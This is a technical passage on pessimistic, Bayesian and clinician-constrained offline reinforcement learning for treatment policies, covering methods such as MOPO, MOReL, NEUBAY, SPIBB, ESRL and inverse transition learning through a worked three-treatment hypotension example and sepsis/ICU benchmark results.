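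More data of the same kind shrink $\alpha$, but they don't shrink the second term if doctors never try the action in question. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, values range from $-20$ to 20. The second term is 3 points if the best policy needs an unknown treatment after 50 hours, and 24 if it needs one after 10 hours. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

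They also show that, with enough data, MOReL does almost as well as the behaviour policy or better. The number of records required grows with the inverse square of the rarest recorded combination's share of decisions. If that share is a thousandth, MOReL needs on the order of a million patient stays, before accounting for further constants.

The two methods differ in practice when a patient briefly needs an unusual dose. A MOPO policy can incur the penalty for an hour or two and then return to familiar treatment. MOReL treats a dose just beyond the known range like a tenfold overdose, since both lead to HALT. But it never has to estimate what happens after an unknown step, which Ni and colleagues say is why it can use simulated rollouts of up to 500 steps, while MOPO typically stops after one to five.

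#### Energy-based models

Recent work combines a cut-off with a penalty. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to give each combination of state, action and next state a number called its energy. Low energy means that the transition is plausible:

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) \propto e^{-E(s,a,s')}$$

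Training lowers the energy of recorded transitions and raises the energy of false ones. Random numbers make poor false examples because the network can reject them too easily. Three random blood pressures, for instance, would usually be impossible for any patient. Fang and colleagues therefore compress each recorded next state into 5 or 10 numbers, change those slightly and convert them back into a state. This tends to produce realistic states that did not follow from the given action, so the network has to learn a sharper boundary around the real transitions. The "manifold" in the title is the small region of realistic states.

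During planning, the method stops a rollout when even the most plausible next state has an energy above a threshold. Otherwise, it subtracts a penalty based on how much the ensemble members disagree about the value of what comes next. Its performance bound therefore needs a valid uncertainty measure only in the low-energy region. This is a weaker assumption than MOPO's, but it makes the method rely more on the energy network, which also has no records of an untried drug and could give it low energy by accident. The method also assigns a value of zero to whatever follows a cut-off, which is pessimistic if rewards are positive. If every hour of illness subtracted a point, zero would be the best value available, and the policy would favor unfamiliar actions that trigger the cut-off.

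On 12 D4RL datasets, the method averaged 80.8, against 80.0 for MOBILE, an earlier penalty method. The gain is small, and the source is a preprint whose conclusion leaves the percentage improvement blank. On the same benchmark, Ni and colleagues list 83.6 for another method, VIPO.

### The worst plausible model

Instead of penalising steps, a planner can consider a whole set $\mathfrak{M}$ of models that fit the records and choose the policy with the best worst case:

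$$\max_{\pi} \min_{m \in \mathfrak{M}} J(\pi, m)$$

This is a *robust* MDP, and the result depends on which models the set contains. One common choice, which Ni and colleagues describe, includes every model whose average distance from the raw frequencies, weighted by the records, is at most a budget $\epsilon$.

In the three-treatment example, 200 patients received fluids, 4 received a vasopressor and nobody received the third drug. With a budget of 0.01 in total variation distance, the worst model can lower the success rate of fluids only from 0.75 to 0.74, because fluids account for almost all the records. The vasopressor accounts for just 4 of the 204 records, so the same budget lets the worst model lower its rate by $0.01 \times 204/4 = 0.51$, from 1.00 to 0.49. For the third drug, the worst model can predict certain failure without using any of the budget. Fluids are therefore the robust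 choice, because they have the highest worst-case success rate.

Finding the worst model exactly is impractical with neural networks. RAMBO (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) instead trains the policy and the model against each other, the policy to raise its predicted value and the model to lower it. Ni and colleagues list an average of 68.9 for RAMBO and 70.3 for MOPO on the same 12 datasets, so RAMBO's more elaborate approach did not improve results there.

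Penalties and worst cases are closely related. Suppose the adversary may choose any distribution for the next state but must pay for departing from the model's prediction, at a price of $\alpha$ per unit of relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Ni and colleagues show that the next state's worst-case worth is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right] - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\operatorname{Var}\left[V(s')\right]$$

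If the next state is equally likely to be worth 8 or 4 points and $\alpha = 10$, the average is 6 and the penalised value is 5.8. This variance can be entirely aleatoric, so the formula also lowers the value of a treatment with thousands of records if its results differ from patient to patient. Some patients may want to avoid that gamble, but this preference is unrelated to distrust of the model.

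### Three treatments under four rules

The *percentile criterion* offers another compromise between the average and the worst case. It ranks policies by a low percentile of their posterior value. The 5th percentile, for instance, is the success rate that the true rate exceeds with 95% posterior probability. For the three treatments, with a uniform prior for the Bayesian rules, the results are:

| Rule | Fluids | Vasopressor | Third drug | Choice |
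|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.748 | 0.833 | 0.500 | Vasopressor |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.717 | 0.692 | 0.211 | Fluids |
| 5th percentile | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.05 | Fluids |
| Worst model, budget 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0 | Fluids |

The planner switches from the vasopressor to fluids when $\lambda$ reaches about 0.78, or when it uses a percentile below about the 20th. A single patient could also change the choice. If one more patient had received the vasopressor and recovered, its score with a one-standard-deviation penalty would be 0.733, and the planner would choose it. With 34 recoveries among 40 patients, the posterior mean would still be 0.833, but the penalised score would rise to 0.777. The penalty therefore shrinks as evidence accumulates, but this requires clinicians to keep using the drug.

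The rules diverge further over a series of decisions. MOPO adds up the penalties for all the steps, as if every estimate could be wrong in the same direction. If a patient passes through 25 states and the estimate for each has an independent error of about 1 point, the penalties add up to 25 points, but the standard deviation of the total is only 5 because the errors partly cancel. A percentile of the total would reflect this. If the same mistaken estimate recurs every hour, however, the errors do not cancel, and 25 is the right figure.

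### Who should set the penalty

In the example, $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 0.9$ lead to different treatments, so whoever chooses the value has to justify it. The parameter converts a rough measure such as ensemble disagreement into an estimate of the model's actual error, which is a technical matter. It also sets how much expected benefit to give up for protection against a bad result, which is a clinical and ethical choice.

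Benchmarks offer little help with either job. Ni and colleagues added penalties of various strengths ($\lambda$) to their own algorithm, which normally has none. On the 12 D4RL datasets, the average score was 80.1 with no penalty, 80.4 at $\lambda = 0.2$, 73.1 at $\lambda = 1$ and 57.4 at $\lambda = 5$. The best value of $\lambda$ varied from task to task. A suitable penalty raised the score from 54 to 106 on one Hopper dataset and from 21 to 36 on a task with a simulated hand, but in simulated mazes every strength they tried made the results much worse.

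Researchers usually choose a method's settings by running the finished policies in the true environment and keeping the settings that perform best. Ni and colleagues say that their method and all those they compare it with were tuned this way. In a hospital, this would mean treating patients with several candidate policies and comparing survival. Published scores therefore show what each method can achieve with information that an offline learner is supposed to lack.

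Without that information, engineers can use held-out records to check whether $u$ is roughly the right size for common treatments, and rescale it if not. They can't do this for untried treatments. Clinicians and patient representatives could then choose the tolerance for bad results, preferably before they see which policy each setting would produce. A percentile is probably easier for them to discuss than $\lambda$, because "95% sure that at least 70% of patients improve" has a clinical meaning. That statement still depends on the prior, so any report of the chosen policy should include the prior and the value of $\lambda$ at which the choice changes.

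### Planning for the average plausible model

If the uniform prior is right, the cautious choice of fluids over the vasopressor leads to an expected 8.6 fewer recoveries per hundred patients. The loss can also become permanent, because a hospital that always gives fluids never collects the data it needs to correct the mistake.

A Bayesian planner maximises the average value over plausible models instead, weighting each model $m$ by its posterior probability given the data $\mathcal{D}$:

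$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(m \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J(\pi, m)\right]$$

This objective has an advantage because it lets the policy use the patient's history. Each observed response is evidence about which model is true, so the policy can try a treatment and later change it. Ghosh and colleagues formalised the idea in 2022 as an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable MDP, is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is which model is true, and this stays fixed for the whole episode. The best policy for this problem explores only when the expected benefit of the information exceeds the expected loss of reward from exploring.

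Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two arms over 100 rounds. Arm 0 succeeds half the time, and the dataset contains only arm 0. Their ensemble's predictions differed about ten times as much for arm 1 as for arm 0. A planner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty therefore always chose arm 0, however good arm 1 was. The Bayesian policy briefly tried arm 1 and then settled on whichever arm looked better.

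Suppose a simplified policy tries arm 1 ten times, then switches to it for good if it succeeds at least six times and otherwise returns to arm 0. Always choosing arm 0 yields 50 expected successes. If arm 1 truly succeeds 90% of the time, the policy yields about 90, a gain of 40. If the true rate is 10%, it yields about 46, a loss of 4. Averaged over a uniform prior on arm 1's success rate, the expected total is 60.

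#### NEUBAY

Controlling a robot is much harder than choosing between the arms of a two-armed bandit, because errors in the dynamics compound. Ni and colleagues built an algorithm for robots called NEUBAY, which treats an ensemble of 100 networks as a rough posterior. It picks one network for each simulated rollout and uses it throughout. The dynamics therefore stay consistent within a rollout, and the policy, which has a memory of the whole episode, can learn to identify them.

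NEUBAY has no uncertainty penalty, so it relies on long rollouts to limit overestimation by reducing the weight of the final value estimate. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this weight falls from 0.95 after 5 steps to 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. On most tasks, the 75th-percentile rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. To limit the model's own errors, NEUBAY ends a rollout when the networks' predictions differ more than they do on any recorded state and action. Lowering this limit from the maximum disagreement in the data to the 90th percentile made the rollouts too short to control overestimation, and the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

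Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It achieved a new best average score on 7 of them, although only 3 of those gains were statistically significant. They also counted how often it ranked among the best methods:

| Type of dataset | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

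In every group of tasks, at least one conservative method had a higher average than NEUBAY. The difference was small on the D4RL robots (83.6 for the best conservative method, 80.1 for NEUBAY) and large in the mazes (64.9 for the best model-based method in the comparison, 28.8 for NEUBAY). NEUBAY's results were weakest on the narrow datasets, which hospital records probably resemble most, since doctors following similar guidelines leave many treatments untried.

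It is also unclear how much of NEUBAY's success comes from adapting. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, the average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL robots and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on a second set of robot tasks. Memory was indispensable only in the mazes. Without it, the average on the four mazes where NEUBAY had any success fell from 43.2 to 1.3. The experiments therefore mainly show that a method can avoid overestimation without penalties, and they give weaker evidence that robots benefit from testing unfamiliar actions.

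### Is adapting an experiment on the patient?

Trying arm 1, as the Bayesian does, can be reasonable even in a hospital, where, unlike in a game, it means experimenting on someone. Doctors already adapt to evidence from the patient when they raise a vasopressor dose, watch the blood pressure and lower the dose again if nothing improves. Few people would object, because the drug is familiar, the effect appears soon and the doctor can reverse the decision. For a patient whose response is uncertain, an adaptive policy may well be safer than one that fixes the dose from averages.

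The reply is much stronger when the drug is untried or the harm is permanent. The 100 rounds could instead be 100 hours of treating one patient, with a first dose of the new drug that may be fatal. The documented drug gives 50 good hours on average, and the ten-try rule gives 60 if the patient survives the dose. The rule therefore has the higher expected reward if the risk of death is below about 17%. Few clinicians would accept a risk close to that for ten more hours of good blood pressure. A reward that gave death its proper weight would lower the threshold, but the planner would still need an estimate of the risk. The records contain no data on this risk, so the estimate would come from the prior, or from the random starting weights of a neural ensemble.

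NEUBAY also learns only within an episode. Its policy adapts as it observes results, but its parameters stay fixed, so it begins each episode with the same beliefs. In a hospital, it could test a harmful drug on one patient, abandon it, and then repeat the test on the next. A clinical trial pools results across patients and has rules for stopping. An adaptive policy would need at least these safeguards, along with the patient's consent to any treatment given partly to gain information.

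In practice, NEUBAY could hardly plan such a test. If the networks disagree more about an untried drug than about anything in the records, a simulated rollout ends after one dose, and the learner has to rely on its value estimate for everything that follows. The two-armed example had no such cut-off. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical. It would be reasonable to let a policy adapt among treatments that doctors already use and understand, and to leave untried ones to trials.

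### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Pessimism can also produce good behaviour for reasons that have little to do with accurate values. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies for the one-legged Hopper robot after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. Many still did better than the policy that produced the data, and some did better than policies trained on the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer, though none of the false rewards favoured staying upright.

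A pessimistic learner avoids states and actions outside the data because it assigns them low values. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this amounts to solving a constrained MDP whose constraint limits how much the policy leaves the data. They call the resulting behaviour a survival instinct. What survival requires depends on the data. In Hopper, for example, an episode ends when the robot falls, so only good movement produces long recordings. A policy that must stay within the data for a long time therefore has to avoid falling. The reward hardly matters if nearly every way of staying within the data is a good one.

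Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms to find out when this holds. It generally held on datasets where longer episodes had higher scores, and on recordings of experts, where staying within the data means acting like an expert. It failed on most data from HalfCheetah, a robot whose episodes all last 1,000 steps no matter how badly it runs. There, policies trained on false rewards mostly did no better than copies of the recorded behaviour. The effect was also weaker on varied data, because agents had more ways to survive without doing well.

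This complicates the evidence for every pessimistic method, because a high score on Hopper may reflect how the dataset was cut rather than the method's ability to find better actions. Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm on false rewards, to measure how much its performance depends on the true one. The same test would suit medical studies. If a sepsis policy looks equally good when trained on scrambled survival outcomes, it did not learn which treatments save lives from the real ones.

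The bias in the data can also work against the user's aims, in which case Li and colleagues warn that even the correct reward may not lead to the right behaviour. Intensive-care records could easily have such a bias. Patients who recover quickly are discharged sooner, so many of the longest records belong to people who stayed ill. If researchers treat discharge as the point where the data run out rather than as a success, a pessimistic learner could learn to select treatments that keep patients in intensive care.

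Li and colleagues also tried to use the survival instinct deliberately. On a set of simulated safety tasks, they deleted every step that had a safety cost and ran ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The resulting policies performed about as well as the best specialised method for each task and mostly kept costs low, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle. This works when a cost marks a place or an action to avoid. But the same medical treatment can succeed or fail by chance, so deleting the failures hides the risk. Of the 200 patients who received fluids, 50 got worse, and deleting those 50 records would make fluids appear never to fail.

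## Using clinicians' past choices as a constraint

Pessimistic planners avoid rarely used treatments because there are few records of them. They do not account for the reason, which is usually that a doctor examined the patient and chose something else. Researchers have used clinicians' choices in three ways. Some limit the new policy to what clinicians did. Others make the clinicians' usual treatment the default and let the policy depart from it only if the evidence passes a test. The most ambitious approach treats the choices themselves as evidence of how patients respond.

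The three-treatment example shows how these approaches differ. In it, 150 of the 200 patients given fluids improved, as did all 4 given a vasopressor, and nobody received the third drug.

### Allowing only recorded treatments

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed *batch-constrained Q-learning* as a cure for extrapolation error. It changes one detail of ordinary Q-learning. When it values the next state, it considers only actions that the dataset contains for that state:

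$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')$$

The learner then never relies on a guess about an untried action. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the learned policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data, from any recorded state, if each action always has the same result and the dataset covers every state its transitions lead to. Under those conditions, a single record is enough to learn what an action does, but it isn't enough with patients. The rule excludes the third drug but allows the vasopressor, and a planner that uses raw frequencies would still give the vasopressor to everyone.

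Continuous doses need a different rule, because the exact dose may never recur. The deep version, BCQ, trains a network to generate $n$ actions similar to those recorded in similar states. A second network adjusts each action by at most $\Phi$, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, BCQ roughly copies the recorded behaviour, and as both grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

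On simulated robots, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the data-producing policy in every test. Simply copying the recorded actions did better than BCQ only when the data came from an expert. BCQ performed much better than the data-producing policy in a test where the expert's actions were random 30% of the time and noisy otherwise. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a version of BCQ for discrete actions, which outperformed the earlier algorithms on Atari games.

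*Conservative Q-learning* keeps every action available but lowers the value of unusual ones. While fitting values to the records, it pushes down the estimates for actions outside the data and pushes up those for recorded actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, the policy's estimated value never exceeds its true value. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the size of the reduction when there is no approximation error. For a single decision, with a weight $w$ that the user sets, it is

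$$w \sum_a \frac{\left(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\right)^2}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}$$

The sum is 0.02 for always giving fluids, 50 for always giving the vasopressor and infinite for always giving the third drug. With $w = 0.01$, the vasopressor's value drops from 1.00 to 0.50, so the planner chooses fluids. But the formula depends on the share of patients who received each treatment, not the number. If 20,000 patients had received fluids and 400 the vasopressor, and all 400 had improved, the same weight would still subtract 0.50 from the vasopressor's value despite strong evidence that the drug works.

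Staying close to average behaviour also works badly if much of that behaviour is poor. On robot data that mixed expert and random actions, conservative Q-learning performed worse as the share of random actions rose.

### Copying clinicians where counts are low

A more direct approach is to set a minimum number of records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) does this with a method called SPIBB. The "baseline" is the existing policy, here the clinicians'. If an action has fewer than $N_\wedge$ records in a given state, the new policy gives it the same probability as the baseline does. The remaining probability all goes to the action that is estimated to be best among those with enough records.

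In the example, clinicians gave fluids to 98% of patients and the vasopressor to 2%. With a threshold of 10 records, only fluids have enough, so SPIBB reproduces the clinicians' policy exactly. With a threshold of 4, the vasopressor also has enough, and SPIBB's policy gives it to every patient.

If all four vasopressor patients had got worse, SPIBB with a threshold of 10 would still give the drug to 2% of patients. Laroche and colleagues also tested a looser version that can use a rare action less often than the baseline did, but never more often, so it would stop giving the drug. This version loses the formal guarantee, but in most tests it was both safer and better. One reason is that a competent baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions. When the data came from random actions instead, the strict version did slightly better.

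The guarantee itself offers little practical protection. Laroche and colleagues extend an earlier result about how many records every state and action would need:

$$N_\wedge = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,2^{|\mathcal{S}|}}{\rho}$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $\zeta$ is the tolerated loss and $\rho$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. One of the SPIBB tests used a grid with 25 cells, four actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and a maximum return of 1. Limiting the loss to 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 8 million records for each combination of cell and action. The experiments typically used thresholds of 10 or 20. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) also chose 10, as the best compromise in its tests. The evidence for SPIBB therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

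Laroche and colleagues tested this unusually thoroughly, repeating the whole process 100,000 times, from generating a dataset to testing the policy, and reporting the average over the worst 1% of runs. On the grid, ordinary planning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, because even large datasets contained some actions only once or twice. A planner with an uncertainty penalty had an excellent average but produced similarly disastrous policies on small datasets. A robust planner stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. The looser version of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in its worst runs.

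SPIBB's advantage depended on how good the baseline was. In randomly generated problems with a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe. With a poor baseline, ordinary planning was also safe, and on small datasets it improved more than SPIBB did. Copying doctors is therefore most useful where they are already good. SPIBB also assumes that the baseline's probabilities are known, but a hospital has to estimate them from its records.

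### Making a departure pass a test

A count threshold ignores how much better the alternative looks. *Expert-supervised reinforcement learning*, or ESRL, takes both the apparent benefit and its uncertainty into account. Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, start from the hypothesis that the best-looking treatment is no better than the clinicians' usual one:

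$$H_0:\; Q(s, a_{\text{new}}) \le Q(s, a_{\text{usual}})$$

The algorithm draws many possible MDPs from the posterior and works backwards from the last decision. At each state and time, it chooses the best treatment by a vote across half of the sampled MDPs. It then estimates the probability of $H_0$ as the share of the other half in which $H_0$ holds. The policy adopts the new treatment if that probability is below a chosen level $\alpha$, and otherwise keeps the usual one. Keeping the usual treatment means that the data are too weak to justify a change, not that the doctors were right.

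With uniform priors, the probability of $H_0$ is 24% for the vasopressor, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ patients stay on fluids. The vasopressor would need ten recoveries out of ten to pass the test. For the third drug, the probability is 75%, so the policy would not try it.

The level $\alpha$ applies to each decision separately. Suppose a standard treatment is known to succeed 80% of the time, and each rare alternative has 13 records and a true success rate of 75%. An alternative passes at $\alpha = 0.05$ only if it succeeded in all 13 records, which has a probability of 2.4%. Among 1,000 such alternatives, spread over many patient states, about 24 would pass by luck. Splitting the sampled MDPs in half doesn't prevent this, because both halves come from the same records.

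Sonabend-W and colleagues tested ESRL on 12,991 sepsis episodes from MIMIC-III, with 1,000 patient states, 25 treatments and a reward based on an organ failure score. The learned policy was very close to the clinicians'. Policies from several other methods differed more and had much lower estimated values. Sonabend-W and colleagues conclude that these data cannot support an improvement on the doctors. The values were estimated with models, not measured in patients treated under the new policies, but recommending so few changes is a point in ESRL's favour.

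### Choices as evidence about the dynamics

SPIBB and ESRL restrict the policy without changing the estimated dynamics. *Inverse Transition Learning* (ITL) changes the estimate itself. If doctors know roughly what works, a treatment they never choose in a given state is probably worse than the ones they do choose, so its absence from the data is evidence about its effects.

The workshop paper *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2023) introduced the idea for a case where the expert's policy is known. The 2026 paper by Benac and colleagues instead infers the expert's choices from the records. Both papers assume that the reward is known and only the dynamics $P$ are unknown.

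The central definition is the *$\epsilon$-ball*, the set of treatments whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best one:

$$B_\epsilon(s;P) = \left\{a : \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a';P) - Q^*(s,a;P) \le \epsilon \right\}$$

Benac and colleagues assume that doctors use every treatment in this set and no others. Treatments inside it are *valid* and the rest are *invalid*. A plausible model then has to satisfy two constraints in every recorded state:

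- **Separation.** If $a$ is valid and $a'$ is invalid, then $Q^*(s,a;P) - Q^*(s,a';P) \ge \epsilon$.
- **Closeness.** If $a$ and $a'$ are both valid, then $|Q^*(s,a;P) - Q^*(s,a';P)| \le \epsilon$.

Separation requires a gap between good and bad treatments. If $\epsilon = 1$ and the valid treatments are worth 10 and 9, every other treatment must be worth 8 or less.

#### Filling the empty cell

For a single decision, let a treatment's value be its probability of success. Fix the rate for fluids at 0.75, since it has 200 records, and set $\epsilon = 0.1$. The remaining question is whether four uses are enough to make the vasopressor valid. For the simulated problems, Benac and colleagues count any recorded treatment as valid. For the hospital data, they require that doctors used it in at least 5% of visits to the state, and the vasopressor's share is only 2%. With uniform priors, the posterior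 means are:

| Treatment | Records alone | Any use is valid | 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Third drug | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

If we assume that clinicians choose drugs competently, the fact that they never used the third drug lowers its estimated success rate from 0.50 to about 0.32 and rules out any rate above 0.65. The standard deviation also falls, from 0.29 to about 0.18. These changes come entirely from the assumption, because nobody has taken the drug.

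The vasopressor shows how strong that assumption can be. Under the 5% rule, the planner gives everyone fluids because doctors rarely used the vasopressor, even though all four patients who received it did well. This keeps the planner from mistaking luck for a drug effect, but it also rules out the drug if it really is better.

#### Computing a single best estimate

With several decisions, the constraints are harder to apply. The value of a treatment depends on the states it leads to, and the values of those states depend on the whole of $P$. Benac and colleagues therefore calculate state values $\tilde{V}$ from a provisional model and policy, and hold them fixed. Separation then becomes linear in $P$:

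$$R(s,a) - R(s,a') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a')\right]\tilde{V}(s') \ge \epsilon$$

Closeness becomes linear in the same way. Among all the models that satisfy the constraints, ITL looks for the one closest to the smoothed counts $\hat{P}$:

$$\min_P \sum_{s,a,s'} N(s,a,s')\left[P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\right]^2$$

This problem is a *quadratic programme*, which standard software solves quickly. The algorithm then recalculates the state values with the new model, adds the resulting constraints to the old ones and solves again. It stops when the model satisfies the original conditions.

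In the example with the 5% rule, the solution changes the estimate for the vasopressor from 1.00 to 0.657 and the estimate for fluids from 0.750 to 0.757. The vasopressor estimate moves about 50 times as far because it has a fiftieth as many records. The third drug has a weight of zero, so only the constraints limit its estimate.

#### Sampling the plausible models

The Bayesian version, BITL, starts from the Dirichlet posterior and keeps only the models that satisfy the constraints. The 2023 paper did this by drawing models from the posterior and discarding those that violated any constraint, but with more constraints, this method discards nearly every draw.

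The 2026 paper uses *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which treats a candidate model as the position of a moving particle. The slope of the log posterior pushes the particle towards more probable models, while its momentum carries it across the space. When a step violates a constraint, the particle bounces off the boundary like a ball off a wall. If $n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, the momentum $m$ becomes

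$$m - 2(m \cdot n)\,n$$

which reverses the part of the motion directed at the boundary and keeps the rest. A run starts from the ITL estimate, and the algorithm rejects the result if the particle ends up outside the permitted region. It rejects about 20% to 60% of samples, which is manageable. The planner finds the best policy for each of 5,000 sampled models and averages these policies.

### A less accurate model can give better decisions

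Benac and colleagues first tested both methods on simulated problems, where the true dynamics are known. One of these, Gridworld, has 25 cells, four directions of movement and a penalty for crossing certain cells. They generated 100 datasets from a near-optimal expert. In the results below, a lower distance means a more accurate model. The last column is the average true value of the policy over the worst 5% of datasets.

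| Method | Distance from true dynamics | States with a near-optimal choice | Worst-5% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed counts | 141 | 37% | −4.7 |
| ITL | 137 | 65% | 109.7 |
| Dirichlet posterior | 160 | 38% | −2.4 |
| BITL | 159 | 78% | 109.0 |

BITL is further from the true dynamics than smoothed counts are, yet its policies are far better in the worst cases. Part of that gap is an artefact, because single draws from a posterior scatter around its mean and so tend to lie further from the truth. It is fairer to compare BITL with the ordinary posterior (distances of 159 and 160) and ITL with the counts (137 and 141). In both comparisons, the constraints hardly change the model's accuracy but greatly improve the decisions.

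A planner only needs to rank the actions correctly, so a less accurate estimate can lead to a better choice. Suppose the vasopressor actually succeeds 70% of the time. The smoothed estimate of 0.83 is closer to the truth than the 0.54 that BITL gives under the 5% rule, but it wrongly ranks the vasopressor above fluids, while BITL's estimate leads to the right choice. The distance measure also counts errors in every cell equally, including those for actions that a sensible policy never takes. In Gridworld, a planner can avoid a move if it knows the move is bad, even if it doesn't know where the move leads.

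An older method also learns dynamics from an expert's choices, but instead of imposing strict constraints, it assumes that the expert picks better actions more often. In Gridworld, its worst-5% value was 108.8, almost the same as ITL's, so most of the gain there must come from using the expert's choices in any form. The strict constraints helped more in the worst 1% of datasets, where the older method averaged 56 and ITL 104. ITL took 0.3 seconds per dataset and the older method about two minutes, while BITL took four hours.

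The ten random worlds each had 15 states, five actions and 50 datasets. ITL chose near-optimal actions in 76% of states and BITL in 75%, compared with 43% for the counts. Benac and colleagues then reversed the reward, so that the best states became the worst, and planned again with the same models. ITL's share fell to 50% and BITL's to 38%, compared with 46% for the counts. These differences are small relative to the variation between datasets, but they suggest that the benefit can disappear when the goal changes. The expert's choices show which actions were bad for the old goal but reveal much less about exactly where those actions lead.

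BITL can give some warning of this. Benac and colleagues sample dynamics models, find the best policy for each, and measure how much these policies differ in value. When the difference was large, BITL's policy tended to do badly in the real environment. The warning works only if the samples include a model close to the true dynamics, and a wrong constraint can exclude such models.

### What the hypotension result measures

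For the hospital test, Benac and colleagues used 1,684 intensive-care stays, containing about 100,000 transitions, from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the MIMIC database. They sorted patients into 36 states by blood pressure, oxygenation, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and level of consciousness. The four actions were no treatment, a vasopressor, fluids, or both. With $\epsilon = 5$, the policies from ITL and BITL chose a valid treatment in 100% of states, compared with 52% for smoothed counts.

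"Valid" here means that doctors gave the treatment at least 5% of the times a patient was in that state. The result therefore measures agreement with common practice and has no direct connection to survival or any other outcome. Nobody knows which treatments were near-optimal for these patients.

The constraints also guarantee the 100% score. Separation puts every valid treatment at least $\epsilon$ above every invalid one in the fitted model, so the model's best policy must choose a valid treatment in every recorded state. The score shows that the algorithm satisfied its constraints, and it would be 100% even if the doctors were wrong about every patient. The 2023 paper likewise attributes its own perfect scores on a simulated problem to the constraints.

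The 52% is more informative. In almost half the states, a planner using the counts recommended something that doctors rarely or never did, which is a reason to be wary of unconstrained planning. But a much simpler rule, a ban like that of Futoma and colleagues with the limit raised from 3% to 5%, would also score 100% without changing the dynamics.

As a harder test of whether the learned dynamics remain useful for another purpose, Benac and colleagues removed oxygenation from the reward and planned again. The resulting policy chose valid treatments in 97% of states with ITL, 90% with BITL and 58% with the counts. This time the constraints did not guarantee the result. But the records contain no choices by doctors pursuing the new goal, so the treatments were presumably still judged against the old practice. The result shows that the policy stayed close to that practice, which may or may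 not be what the new goal requires.

Benac and colleagues also chose the value of $\epsilon$ that agreed best with clinicians' held-out choices. Results at $\epsilon = 10$ and $15$ were similar, which is reassuring about the chosen value, but neither finding shows whether clinicians choose well.

### Why a treatment may be missing

ITL classes every treatment missing from the records as a bad one. That is reasonable for a drug that doctors know well and avoid in kidney failure. In such cases, ITL recovers some of the information about the drug's danger that the records lack.

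A treatment can also be missing because the hospital didn't stock it, because it was expensive or out of fashion, or because nobody had invented it yet. If the third drug came on the market after the last record and succeeds 90% of the time, ITL still caps its estimated success rate at 0.65. More records of fluids from the same years would only increase the model's confidence in that cap. For a new drug, the older Dirichlet estimate, with its wide uncertainty, better reflects what is known.

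Doctors may also avoid a drug for reasons that the reward leaves out. The hypotension reward counts only blood pressure, oxygenation and creatinine. If a drug raised blood pressure but damaged the fingers, doctors might avoid it, and ITL would wrongly infer that it was bad for blood pressure, oxygenation or the kidneys. Benac and colleagues extended ITL to learn the reward along with the dynamics. In Gridworld the extension did about as well as ITL with the true reward, but it started with the correct reward at the goal. With patients, doctors might avoid a drug either because it doesn't work or because it has a side effect that the reward omits, and their choices could look the same in both cases.

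A hospital could at least ask its pharmacists which treatments were available when, and apply the constraint only to treatments that doctors had a real chance to choose. A softer constraint would also help. Let $q$ be the probability that doctors rejected the third drug on its merits. Its estimated success rate is then $0.325q + 0.5(1-q)$, or 0.36 at $q = 0.8$, and the drug still has a 7% chance of exceeding the cap. A later trial could build on that chance, but the hard constraint sets it to zero.

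#### When doctors share a mistake

A mistake that most doctors share is much more serious than occasional errors by individual doctors, which the 5% rule usually filters out. Doctors avoided beta blockers in heart failure because the drugs weaken the heartbeat, until large trials in the 1990s showed that they reduce deaths. Records from before those trials would have led ITL to the wrong conclusion, and a few patients who did well on the drugs would hardly have changed it.

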